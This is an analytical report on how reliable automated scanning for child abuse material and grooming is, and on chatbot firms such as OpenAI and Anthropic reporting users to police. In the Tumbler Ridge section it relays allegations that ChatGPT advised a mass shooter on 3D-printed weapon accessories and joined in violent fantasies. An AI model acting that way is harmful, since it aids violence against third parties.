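The false positive rates of 5 to 7% mentioned earlier come from internal research at ZAC NRW, the prosecutors' central cybercrime unit in North Rhine-Westphalia. Wilde reports that the wrongly flagged pictures included flowers and babies in nappies, and attributes the flowers to shortcut learning, in which a model learns any regularity that happens to predict the label in its training data.

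The developers had tuned these classifiers to avoid misses, which are the greater risk when police already have a suspect's devices. A provider scanning everyone's messages would choose a much higher threshold, so the 5 to 7% rate does not predict how live scanning would perform. The rate is still high for forensic work. *PHASER*, a paper on testing perceptual hashes, cites earlier research describing 1% as excessive for an examiner.

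Without the matching recall figures, nobody can judge how much the ZAC NRW systems gained from accepting so many false alarms. A Bundestag document reports a *Trefferquote* (hit rate) of 90% or more for AIRA, a classifier that the unit developed with Microsoft and presented in May 2021. *Trefferquote* can mean recall, but people also use it for the share of all files that a tool sorts correctly.

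Supporters of scanning reply that providers can set the threshold wherever they like. Child Safety in Europe's *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) argues that developers tune their classifiers for extremely high precision and that trained analysts then confirm each flag. It acknowledges the trade-off with recall but maintains that high precision ensures the protection of "all children suffering sexual abuse". It gives no test figures for precision or recall.

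Some newer tests cover parts of the screening task. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined software that finds any picture of a child, so that AI developers can remove them from training data. On 10,000 captioned web images, the best method that used both image and caption found 93.9% of the pictures of children. It also flagged 35% of the other pictures, and only 35.2% of its flags were correct. About one image in six therefore showed a child. If only one in a thousand did, about 0.3% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

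For that study's purpose, a high rate of false positives is tolerable because the developer loses only a harmless training picture each time. The researchers were more concerned about misses. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, one of them, Cretu, called the recall of about 94% "far from perfect", because a small error rate leaves many pictures of children in a collection of billions.

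*REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images, a related task that does not involve abuse material. At the default threshold, the detectors caught an average of about 70% of the fakes in the standard set and 45% in a harder set. Their false positive rates averaged 16% but ranged from under 1% to 59%. One detector ranked fake images above real ones fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still caught only 12% of the fakes in the harder set, because it scored almost everything below the threshold. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the 0.81 score for a tool that, at its default threshold, misses most of the harder fakes.

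### Classifiers for text

In the 2022 impact assessment for its proposed scanning law, the European Commission put the accuracy of Microsoft's grooming detector at 88%, which it took to mean that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. The figure is therefore precision, and it doesn't measure how much grooming the tool misses or what share of innocent conversations it flags. It also holds only for traffic with the same base rate. If Microsoft measured it on traffic where one conversation in 1,000 was grooming, the tool's precision would be about 7% on traffic where one in 100,000 was.

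*Overview of the International Sexual Predator Identification Competition at PAN-2012* (Inches and Crestani) gives fuller numbers from a public competition held in 2012. The organisers gave the teams chat logs from about 219,000 users, of whom 254 were sexual predators. The winning team named 204 people and was right about 200 of them, a precision of 98% and a recall of 79%. Its false positive rate was about 1 in 55,000 users.

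That is an impressive result, but the base rate in the test was roughly one in 860. With one predator per million users, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%. The test data were also easier to classify than real messages in one respect. The predators were talking to adult volunteers who posed as children, while the innocent chats came from other websites, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognising the source. The innocent chats included sexual conversations between adults, which made the test harder, but these don't show how a classifier would handle flirtation between two fifteen-year-olds.

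Threats raise a different difficulty because the same sentence can be a plan, a joke between friends, a song lyric or a line from a story. Most of the relevant tests concern offensive language in public posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet in that dialect offensive when the researchers prompted them to consider the writer's dialect. A human reviewer who does not know the dialect may therefore make the same mistake as the classifier.

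Language models can have a similar problem. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models short texts by hypothetical defendants. The models were more likely to suggest conviction when the text was in African American English. Today's models are much more capable than the ones tested, and the task was not threat detection, so the size of the effect may not carry over. All three tests used English, and a tool's error rate in English is a poor guide to its error rate in Maltese, or in the mixture of languages that many families use at home.

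### Can anyone measure errors on material nobody has seen?

Wilde argues that the error rates of tools that search for new abuse images cannot be established, which is a more basic problem than high error rates. A hash matcher is straightforward to test because its list of known images shows which matches are correct. Wilde maintains that no such reference can exist for images that nobody has identified. The Commission's proposal relies on regular checks of false positive and false negative rates on representative samples, but on this view nobody can assemble a representative sample of unidentified material. Better models and more reviewers would not help, because there would be no established error rate for them to improve.

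Wilde draws on a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing. One can use a sample of animals to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a species not yet seen, but not to tell what that species will be. Even this estimate assumes that the population stays the same, whereas offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The argument is much stronger for misses than for false positives, because measuring the false positive rate requires no abuse material. A provider could run a classifier silently on a random sample of its traffic and have reviewers count the false flags. Reviewers would have to look at some innocent people's private pictures and would sometimes disagree about whether a person was 17 or 19, but the estimate would still be usable. A test on donated messages could provide a rougher estimate before deployment.

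Recall is harder to measure, because reviewers would have to read millions of unflagged messages for each miss they found. They could save effort by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold. This would find near misses but overlook any threats the classifier had scored as completely harmless, which may include the worst failures.

A more practical reply is to hold back newly discovered material for testing. Images that investigators find after a classifier's training ends are new to it, even though people have now labelled them. Suppose police search phones in unrelated cases and find 200 new abuse images that had already passed through a scanned service. If the classifier had flagged 120 of them, its recall on that material was 60%. This avoids Wilde's objection in its literal form, because the images only have to be new to the software.

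However, the sample may bias the estimate. Offenders whom the police catch may be more careless than others and may send different kinds of pictures. If the searches began with a flag from the same classifier, the sample would contain too many of its successes and the recall would look better than it is. Wilde is right that nobody can establish recall for all new material in advance, but a provider can still measure false positives directly and estimate recall for offenders found by means other than the classifier. These measurements would be enough to reject a bad classifier, though not to certify a good one, so the conclusion that there is nothing to measure goes too far.

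### From the laboratory to live traffic

Laboratory tests are good for exposing specific weaknesses. Steinebach's cropped photos and the blurred portraits revealed failures that would be hard to notice in live traffic, where nobody knows which copies the software missed. Researchers can also use these tests to compare several tools on the same pictures, and can disprove a claim much more easily than they can confirm one.

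Conditions in the field can affect results more than the model does. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes software that looks for children on workplace cameras. The one well-placed camera captured a usable face for 35 to 39% of the people it tracked, and the other five did so for less than 2%. The system confirmed 48% of cases where a child's face was detectable, and it missed every child whose face it never found. Some faces were so small and badly lit that a human reviewer could neither confirm nor refute the estimated age. Screenshots, heavy compression and pictures taken in the dark cause similar problems on messaging services.

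A test of the software also leaves out mistakes that arise elsewhere, such as a wrong entry on the list or a hijacked account. Its results apply only to the settings the testers used, and Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's distance limit secret.

The most useful missing test would check a large and varied set of innocent photos against the real list of hashes, at the limit that providers use. Independent researchers can't do this because they have no access to the list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse material to help with an evaluation, but had received no positive answer by the time they submitted their paper. Apple's run of 100 million photographs shows that a company with access to the hashes can run such a test without showing anyone the abuse images.

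## Police and company figures on scanning for child abuse material

Companies that voluntarily scan Europeans' private messages must report each year how often their tools are wrong. The European Commission's report of November 2025 collects the figures that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo submitted for 2023 and 2024, along with statistics from national police forces. Unlike laboratory results, the companies' figures come from real traffic. But each company calculated them in its own way, and none used the standard form required by law.

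### What the error ratios measure

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm | All hash matches |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal | All items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action | All flags for new material or grooming |
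| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed | Appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | | |

Google's error ratio halved in a year, but there were only 18 errors in 2023 and 10 in 2024, so the fall could be due to chance. The ratio also covers little of what Google reports. The 1,834 matches led to 508 reports from the whole EU in 2024, while Czech police alone counted 1,439 reports from Google that year. Most of the Czech reports presumably came from services that this law does not cover, such as file storage, where the error ratio could be different.

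Meta's ratio, which looks more than four times better than Google's, counts only successful appeals. Users appealed about 5% of Meta's decisions in 2024, and Meta restored 2.3% of the items they appealed. If the other 95% contained errors at the same rate, Meta would have made about 35,000 mistakes that year instead of 1,800. The real number is probably lower than 35,000, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some innocent users abandon their accounts instead of appealing, and Meta may have wrongly rejected some appeals.

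Yubo's figure is the only one for tools that judge uncatalogued pictures and conversations, and it is by far the highest. Yubo identified 3,742 cases of grooming in 2024, so if moderators dismissed 13% of the grooming flags, they dismissed about 560. Some of those may have been real grooming but too ambiguous to act on, so the 13% only roughly measures how often the software was wrong.

Microsoft reversed its decisions on 34 items but gave no ratio. Those 34 would be about 0.2% of the items it identified in the EU over the two years, or 0.06% of those it identified worldwide.

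### How rare the hits are

Unlike most of the other companies, Microsoft submitted figures for how much it scanned. It processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 of them as child abuse material. In 2024 it processed 9.6 billion and identified about 26,000. The share was the same in both years, 0.00027%, or one item in about 370,000. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, found three abuse images among some 49 million pictures and videos from the EU over the two years, or one in 16 million.

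These shares only approximate base rates, because they leave out everything the software missed. They show that the earlier example's base rate of one in a million was realistic, and that base rates can vary more than fortyfold between services. A tool with a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about one false flag for every three correct ones on Microsoft's traffic, and about 16 false flags for every correct one on LinkedIn's.

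Microsoft's figures also set an upper limit on the errors that survive its checks. Even if every item it identified had been innocent, it would have misjudged fewer than three items in a million. This limit applies to the whole process, not to the software alone, because the count may exclude flags that reviewers rejected.

That conclusion does not extend to classifiers. The Commission cites a claim by Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds detection software, that its classifier can reach 99% precision, and says this means "a 0.1% false positive rate". The two figures are consistent only if roughly a tenth of the items in the test were abuse material. On Microsoft's 2024 traffic, a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 9.6 million false flags. Precision would be below 0.3% even if the classifier found all 26,000 items that Microsoft identified. Thorn's customers can set a stricter threshold,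 but the classifier would then miss more abuse material.

### Why German police set aside half the reports

The error figures cited in Germany are much larger. NCMEC sent 205,728 reports to the federal criminal police, the BKA, in 2024. Of these, 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a press release from the Bundesministerium des Innern (interior ministry). The share was about 50% a year earlier. In June 2026 the government gave parliament a figure of about 60%, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2026).

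Critics of scanning treat the remaining reports as errors. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article for the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, Meister (2026) calls them *Falschmeldungen* (false reports). Donata Vogtschmidt, the Left Party politician whose question prompted the government's answer, uses the same word and says they make up almost half of the total, though the government's own figure is closer to 40%.

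The German figures measure something different from Google's, whose reviewers rejected about one match in 200. Company reviewers decide whether the material is apparent abuse material that US law requires the company to report. German police decide whether it points to a crime under German law and offers a starting point for an investigation. They may mark a correctly detected report "not relevant" because a picture is reportable in the United States but legal in Germany, because the age of the person in it cannot be established, or because a conversation is too fragmentary to prove anything. Swedish authorities likewise told the Commission that not all the NCMEC reports they receive describe crimes under Swedish law.

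Some of the 99,375 reports that the BKA set aside in 2024 were surely mistakes by software or reviewers, but the published totals do not separate them from the rest. The critics' argument about the consequences is stronger. Someone whose legal picture ends up with the police has lost their privacy whether the software misread the picture or a US reviewer applied a different law. The German figure is quite a good measure of how many reports the whole system produces that German police have no use for, but it is of little use for judging how well the software works.

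Not everyone in the other half is necessarily an offender. From 2021 to 2024, German law classed possession of child abuse images as a serious crime, and prosecutors could not drop even minor cases. Since a reform in June 2024, they can. The Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), a government answer to parliament, gives two examples of people who might benefit: a person whose phone automatically downloaded a picture from a group chat, and a parent who finds such a picture on a child's phone and forwards it to teachers or other parents to warn them. In both cases the software would have flagged the picture correctly, and the police would be right to call it relevant. The government has no statistics on how many cases prosecutors have dropped for such reasons.

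*Sexual abuse*, an article by the German technology news site heise on the BKA's 2024 figures, reports that 40% of suspects in child and youth pornography cases combined were themselves children or teenagers. The interior ministry says that many of these young suspects filmed themselves or passed pictures on to friends without realising that it could be a crime.

Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because of the hijacked accounts that Wilde describes. The state has about a fifth of Germany's population. If it received a fifth of the 106,353 relevant reports, and each of the 2,300 cases began with one of them, roughly one relevant report in ten implicated the victim of a hacker. This estimate is crude, because several reports can concern one account and not all cases begin with an NCMEC report. But it is about twenty times Google's error ratio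 for 2024, which excludes such cases.

### True reports that lead nowhere

A correct report can also fail to identify a suspect. According to heise, BKA president Holger Münch said that 75% of leads currently identify one. He expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to record which customer was using which IP address, the number that identifies a connection, and keep those records for three months. On his figures, about a fifth of all leads fail because the provider never kept the record or has already deleted it, a problem that better detection software would not solve.

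Münch also said that the BKA passed cases from the NCMEC reports to the German states 16,000 times in 2024, or only once for every six or seven relevant reports. Bundling may explain part of the gap, because one user can trigger many reports, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a success rate of 75%. The government told parliament that the BKA forwards a report to the local authority after assessing it, which also suggests a larger number. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it would be unwise to treat 16,000 as the number of useful reports.

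Police in the United States need warrants to open unviewed files. They also cannot easily tell which reports to investigate first, according to the study by the Stanford Internet Observatory. Two reports may look almost identical even though only one would lead to a child who is currently being abused. Investigating a report that produces no result therefore delays work on others, including urgent ones.

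A shortage of police staff makes this worse. Karner (2026), Austria's interior minister, told parliament that the country received 15,882 reports in 2023, 18,276 in 2024 and 21,830 in 2025. The federal police unit that works to identify suspects and victims was set up with five posts in 2018 and still has five. In 2025 that meant about 20 reports per officer per working day. Austrian law obliges the police to follow up every initial suspicion of such a crime. Swedish police ran a national operation in 2023 to work through NCMEC reports they had left aside, some since 2018.

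The next table follows the reports a little further. The figures come from the European Commission, apart from the German count of relevant reports.

| Country | Reports in 2024 | Next stage for which there is a count | Children identified in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 | 106,353 relevant under German law | 19,344, with or without an online report |
| Belgium | 26,752 (NCMEC's count) | 4,284 actionable | No figure |
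| Sweden | 23,834 | 14 final convictions linked to NCMEC reports | 118 |
| Austria | 18,276 | 334 convictions, not all necessarily linked to reports | 6 |
| Ireland | 13,334 | 72 charges and summonses | 73 |
| Denmark | 10,918 | 2,097 cases opened | 105 |

These figures cannot be ranked as success rates because Belgium counted reports that were fit to investigate, Denmark counted cases, and Ireland counted charges, which may stem from reports of earlier years. Several reports often belong to one case. The number of reports is also a poor indicator of the number of investigations. In Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024 while the number of cases opened fell by 15%. The additional reports may have been duplicates or weak leads, or the police may have lacked the capacity for more cases.

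The number of reports is uncertain. NCMEC says it sent EU countries about 951,000 reports in 2024, but the member states recorded only 709,000, including some from other sources. Poland recorded 9,293, compared with NCMEC's count of 79,174. Latvia recorded 30, compared with NCMEC's 6,618, because Latvia counts only reports that led to criminal proceedings. The European Commission attributes the differences to incomplete record-keeping.

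In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues from the far-right party AfD sent the German government a list of questions titled *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*. They asked how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction after the BKA sorted them. They also asked whether an officer checks every hash match before anyone is prosecuted. A full answer to the first question would show the value of the reports better than any figure now available.

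### Children identified and offenders convicted

The Commission's tables add up to 22,473 children identified in the EU in 2024, of whom 19,344, or 86%, are in Germany. The German figure is the sum of two numbers in the interior ministry's press release, the 18,085 children and 1,259 teenagers whom police recorded as victims of sexual abuse that year. It therefore includes children whose abuse was discovered because they told a teacher, and cases with no connection to the internet. The Commission acknowledges that the German data are not limited to provider reports.

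The newest figures also don't show how many victims police found through scanning, though they do show that the problem is large and not shrinking. German police recorded 20,051 minors as victims in 2025, according to The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026). The federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (UBSKM) counts 17,126 cases of child abuse that year, up from 16,354 in 2024, in *Zahlen und Fakten Sexualisierte Gewalt gg. Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026).

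Austria and Denmark give cleaner numbers because they counted only children whom police identified through NCMEC reports. From 2022 to 2024, Austria found 25 such children, or about one for every 1,770 reports, and Denmark found 294, or about one for every 97. Both are wealthy countries of similar size that get their reports from NCMEC, so the eighteenfold difference probably comes from how they count and how much they investigate rather than from the quality of the reports.

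A count of identified children also leaves out some of the benefit. Police in one country may find a picture that leads colleagues elsewhere to the victim, and a search that began with an old picture may uncover a child who is being abused now. Removing known pictures also spares victims, including those police identified years ago, from having strangers continue to view their abuse. The Commission refers to millions of images and videos taken out of circulation. The benefit to a child whom police reach in time is enormous, so even the low Austrian figure does not prove that the reports were not worth having.

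Convictions are even harder to trace to company reports. Germany reported 1,779 convictions in 2023 and France 1,223, but neither could say how many began with a company's report. Only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that they had counted only convictions that did. Sweden had 232 convictions linked to NCMEC over three years in which it received 63,226 reports, or about one for every 270 reports. Estonia had 18 convictions and, by NCMEC's count, 15,286 reports, or about one for every 850. Both rates will rise as courts finish pending cases, since Sweden had 123 convictions for 2022 but only 14 for 2024. The rates also understate the share of reported people who were convicted, because one offender can account for dozens of reports.

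The law also required the Commission to assess whether the derogation, the exception from EU privacy rules that allows scanning, is proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justify the intrusion into users' private lives. The Commission found the available data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer". It inferred that voluntary reporting had helped police identify a significant number of victims, but it could not calculate how many. It added that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate".

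That last statement is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of evidence that a measure is disproportionate does little to support it when nobody has collected that evidence. The evidence would consist of the number of innocent people flagged, what happened to them, and how many victims police would have found anyway. The companies and member states supplied almost none of this. The companies also did not tell the Commission whether they had used the least intrusive technology available or assessed the effects on privacy in advance.

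The Commission also argues that proportionality should not be judged by a fixed number of rescued children, given how badly abuse damages a child's life. This is reasonable in that no one can say that rescuing 100 children would justify scanning but rescuing 99 would not. But the size of the benefit still matters when comparing scanning with other uses of the same effort, such as assigning more investigators to the reports police already have.

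### Two gaps in the EU permission

EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor private messages without users' consent. The law began to cover messaging services in December 2020, but the temporary exception that permits scanning did not exist until July 2021, which left a gap. A second gap opened in 2026. The two gaps offer a rough test of how much depends on the exception.

During the first gap, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, and NCMEC reports about the EU fell by more than half over the following months. Before the second gap, the BKA warned of a "drastic decline" in reports. The BDK (2026), a German detectives' union, warned that investigators would lose important leads and asked for hash matching to remain as a minimum standard.

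The exception expired on 3 April 2026, but the expected decline in reports did not follow. Meister reported that in late June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from the United States, compared with an average of 562 in 2024. The monthly totals had dipped slightly, but the BKA said that they often fluctuate and that it could see no concrete link to the lapse. The exception came back into force in July.

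Meister concludes that the law is unnecessary, but the more direct explanation is that the companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would, relying on other EU rules or their own terms of service. The lapse in 2026 therefore shows that these four companies were willing to scan without the exception. It can't show what police would lose if scanning stopped or settle whether the companies were entitled to continue.

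The lapse would have had a smaller effect than the first gap even if all the companies had stopped scanning. The exception covers messages and email, and the share of NCMEC's reports about the EU that came from chat, messaging and email services fell from 68% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, according to the Commission. Different rules apply to social media posts and files in online storage. The BKA also gets leads from hotlines in other countries and from its own investigations.

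Most of that shift happened between 2023 and 2024, while the permission was in force. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell 59%, from about 832,000 to 344,000, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose 12%. NCMEC attributes part of the drop to companies that introduced end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. Worldwide, reports fell from 35.9 million to 19.9 million over the same period, then rose slightly to 21.3 million in 2025. A few companies' decisions about encryption have thus reduced reports more than the 2026 lapse did.

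New legal duties can increase the number of reports. NCMEC's reports of grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024, the year in which US companies had to start reporting the online enticement of children. Some of the rise may reflect more grooming, especially sexual extortion of teenagers for money. France placed 28,737 reports in a category that combines such extortion with the corruption of minors, and extortion made up much of it. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse there is, because it can triple when a reporting duty begins and more than halve when companies encrypt their services.

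## Chatbot companies that report users to the police

US law requires chatbot companies to report child abuse material, but lets them decide whether to tell the police that a user may be planning violence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both sometimes report such users. Screening for planned violence is harder than looking for known abuse images, partly because reviewers have to predict what a user will do.

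### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a four-stage procedure. Classifiers, blocklists and AI reasoning models first scan users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for deeper investigation, or treat it as a breach of the rules, which may lead to a ban. In the small share of cases investigated further, staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

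OpenAI does not require a user to have stated a target, a means or a time before it reports them to the police. Its reason is that someone may be about to attack without telling a chatbot these things. That is surely true, but these details are also some of the best evidence that a person has a plan and not just an angry fantasy. Without them, a reviewer has to rely more on tone.

OpenAI does not report users to the police if they threaten only themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. ChatGPT points them to helplines instead. OpenAI also takes steps short of contacting the police when users seem fixated on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end such chats automatically, and that since July parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account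 over violence.

Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* does not list police referrals among the company's enforcement actions. Counting successful appeals, as Meta does for its error figures, would therefore probably miss wrongful referrals.

Anthropic publishes less about how it decides whether to report a user. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, which lets Anthropic share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That is broader than OpenAI's wording, because it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic insists on a warrant or other valid legal process unless it believes there is an emergency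 that may result in imminent physical harm or death. On paper, Anthropic therefore needs a stronger reason to answer a police request without a warrant than to contact the police itself.

Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reproduces a clause from Google's privacy notice for YouTube Kids that allows disclosure outside Google on a "good-faith belief". The clause has the same gaps, but it covers a video app, so it is a poor guide to how Google handles threats made to its chatbot, Gemini.

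### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada. The user's messages referred to gun violence, and employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*. They banned the account but decided not to alert the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

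OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting. Once the shooter's name was public, the company found that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February, and the justice minister threatened new legislation if the company did not change its approach.

Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It would refer the same account under the new criteria.

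The basic standard, an imminent and credible risk, has hardly changed, but reviewers now need less evidence to conclude that a user meets it. O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria, and without one, the looser criteria help only with new flags.

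The software had identified the right person, so the dispute over June 2025 is about the threshold for a referral, not detection. The second account is a different kind of failure. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays allegations that ChatGPT advised the shooter on 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. Any such conversation after the ban took place on the second account, which the reviewers in June could not have seen. That conversation would count against OpenAI's detection of banned users and ChatGPT's own behaviour, but not against the reviewers' judgement.

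Whether that judgement was wrong depends partly on how many other accounts looked just as alarming, a number OpenAI has not published. Suppose that for every user who went on to kill, reviewers saw 100 accounts like this one. Referring them all would have meant 99 needless police inquiries, which most people would accept for a good chance of saving eight lives. If the number were 100,000, the inquiries would overwhelm the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard, though with hindsight a report would have been better.

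### Why one known miss lowers the threshold

A missed threat like Tumbler Ridge becomes widely known. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026) reports 30 new lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting, which British Columbia's premier fully supports. The province and a school district are also suing OpenAI over its alleged failure to warn the police, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police before Tumbler Ridge*.

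A false referral is much less visible. An innocent person whom the police have questioned about violent messages has good reason to keep quiet about it. The police may never tell the company that its report led nowhere. Someone who avoids mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot for fear of being reported leaves no record.

By the earlier rule, the threshold should fall as the harm of a miss (M) grows relative to the harm of a false flag (F). A company that considers only harm to itself will count lawsuits and public anger in M, but almost nothing in F, because the innocent user bears most of that harm. It will therefore set a lower threshold than it would if it counted the harm to everyone. A reputation for informing on users could raise the threshold, as could the expense of investigating more cases. But a reputation for failing to prevent a massacre is probably worse, and OpenAI changed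 its criteria in the direction this reasoning predicts.

### What "over 200 referrals" leaves out

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not reveal the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria have increased referrals.

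Referrals over violence are rare compared with reports of child abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals. Anthropic's published figures show 29 requests from governments in the second half of 2025, none of them emergency requests. They do not show how often Anthropic contacts the police on its own initiative.

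To calculate error rates for OpenAI's referrals, outsiders would need at least three more numbers:

- the number of users screened, without which there is no false positive rate;
- the number of flags the software raised, without which nobody can separate its mistakes from those of the reviewers;
- the outcomes, meaning how many of the people referred really were planning violence, without which there is no precision.

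Recall would also require an estimate of how many dangerous users OpenAI did not refer.

The table shows how little we can conclude from the published figure. Its three hypothetical cases all assume that OpenAI screened 500 million users in the quarter (O'Leary mentions only "hundreds of millions") and referred exactly 200 of them.

| Users planning violence | Of these, referred | Innocent users referred | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
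|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 76% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% | 1 in 5 million |
| 5,000 | 10 | 190 | 5% | 0.2% | 1 in 2.6 million |

All three rows fit the published figure equally well. The false positive rate is tiny in each, and would be only 1 in 2.5 million even if all 200 people were innocent. OpenAI could therefore truthfully claim that it refers almost none of its innocent users, even if nearly everyone it referred was innocent.

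Outcomes would be hard to judge even if OpenAI published them. When the police visit somebody and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have been going to attack anyone. It would help to follow up the users whom reviewers banned but narrowly decided not to refer. If almost none of them hurt anyone, most of the people just above the threshold were probably harmless too.

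### Right or wrong in a single case

OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. According to Rijo, one of them concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in detention before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

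If the lawyer is right about the replies, the gap is serious, because the user's words mean something different if the chatbot had suggested a story or encouraged him than if he brought up the killing himself. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT telling that user, "You can still be twisted". Replies like this can help a defendant and embarrass the company, so it is unsatisfactory for the company to choose which half of a conversation the police see. The missing half would not necessarily clear the farmer, though, and the risk to a child may well have justified keeping him away from his son while the police investigated. Without a verdict or the full conversation, an outsider cannot tell whether this referral was right.

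A case in Palm Beach County, Florida, is easier to judge. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays reporting by USA Today, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT about a break-up, then threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Here too, the police received only the user's messages, but a deputy who read two months of them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The police then visited the woman, who had screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

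The referral was right in that it led the police to a real crime against a frightened woman, and there was evidence of that crime outside the chat. It is still not known whether he would have killed her. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

The best-known arrest linked to Anthropic took place elsewhere in Florida. According to the arrest report that Constantin describes, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had got a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the statements, and that human reviewers read them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic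 had not commented publicly by early October.

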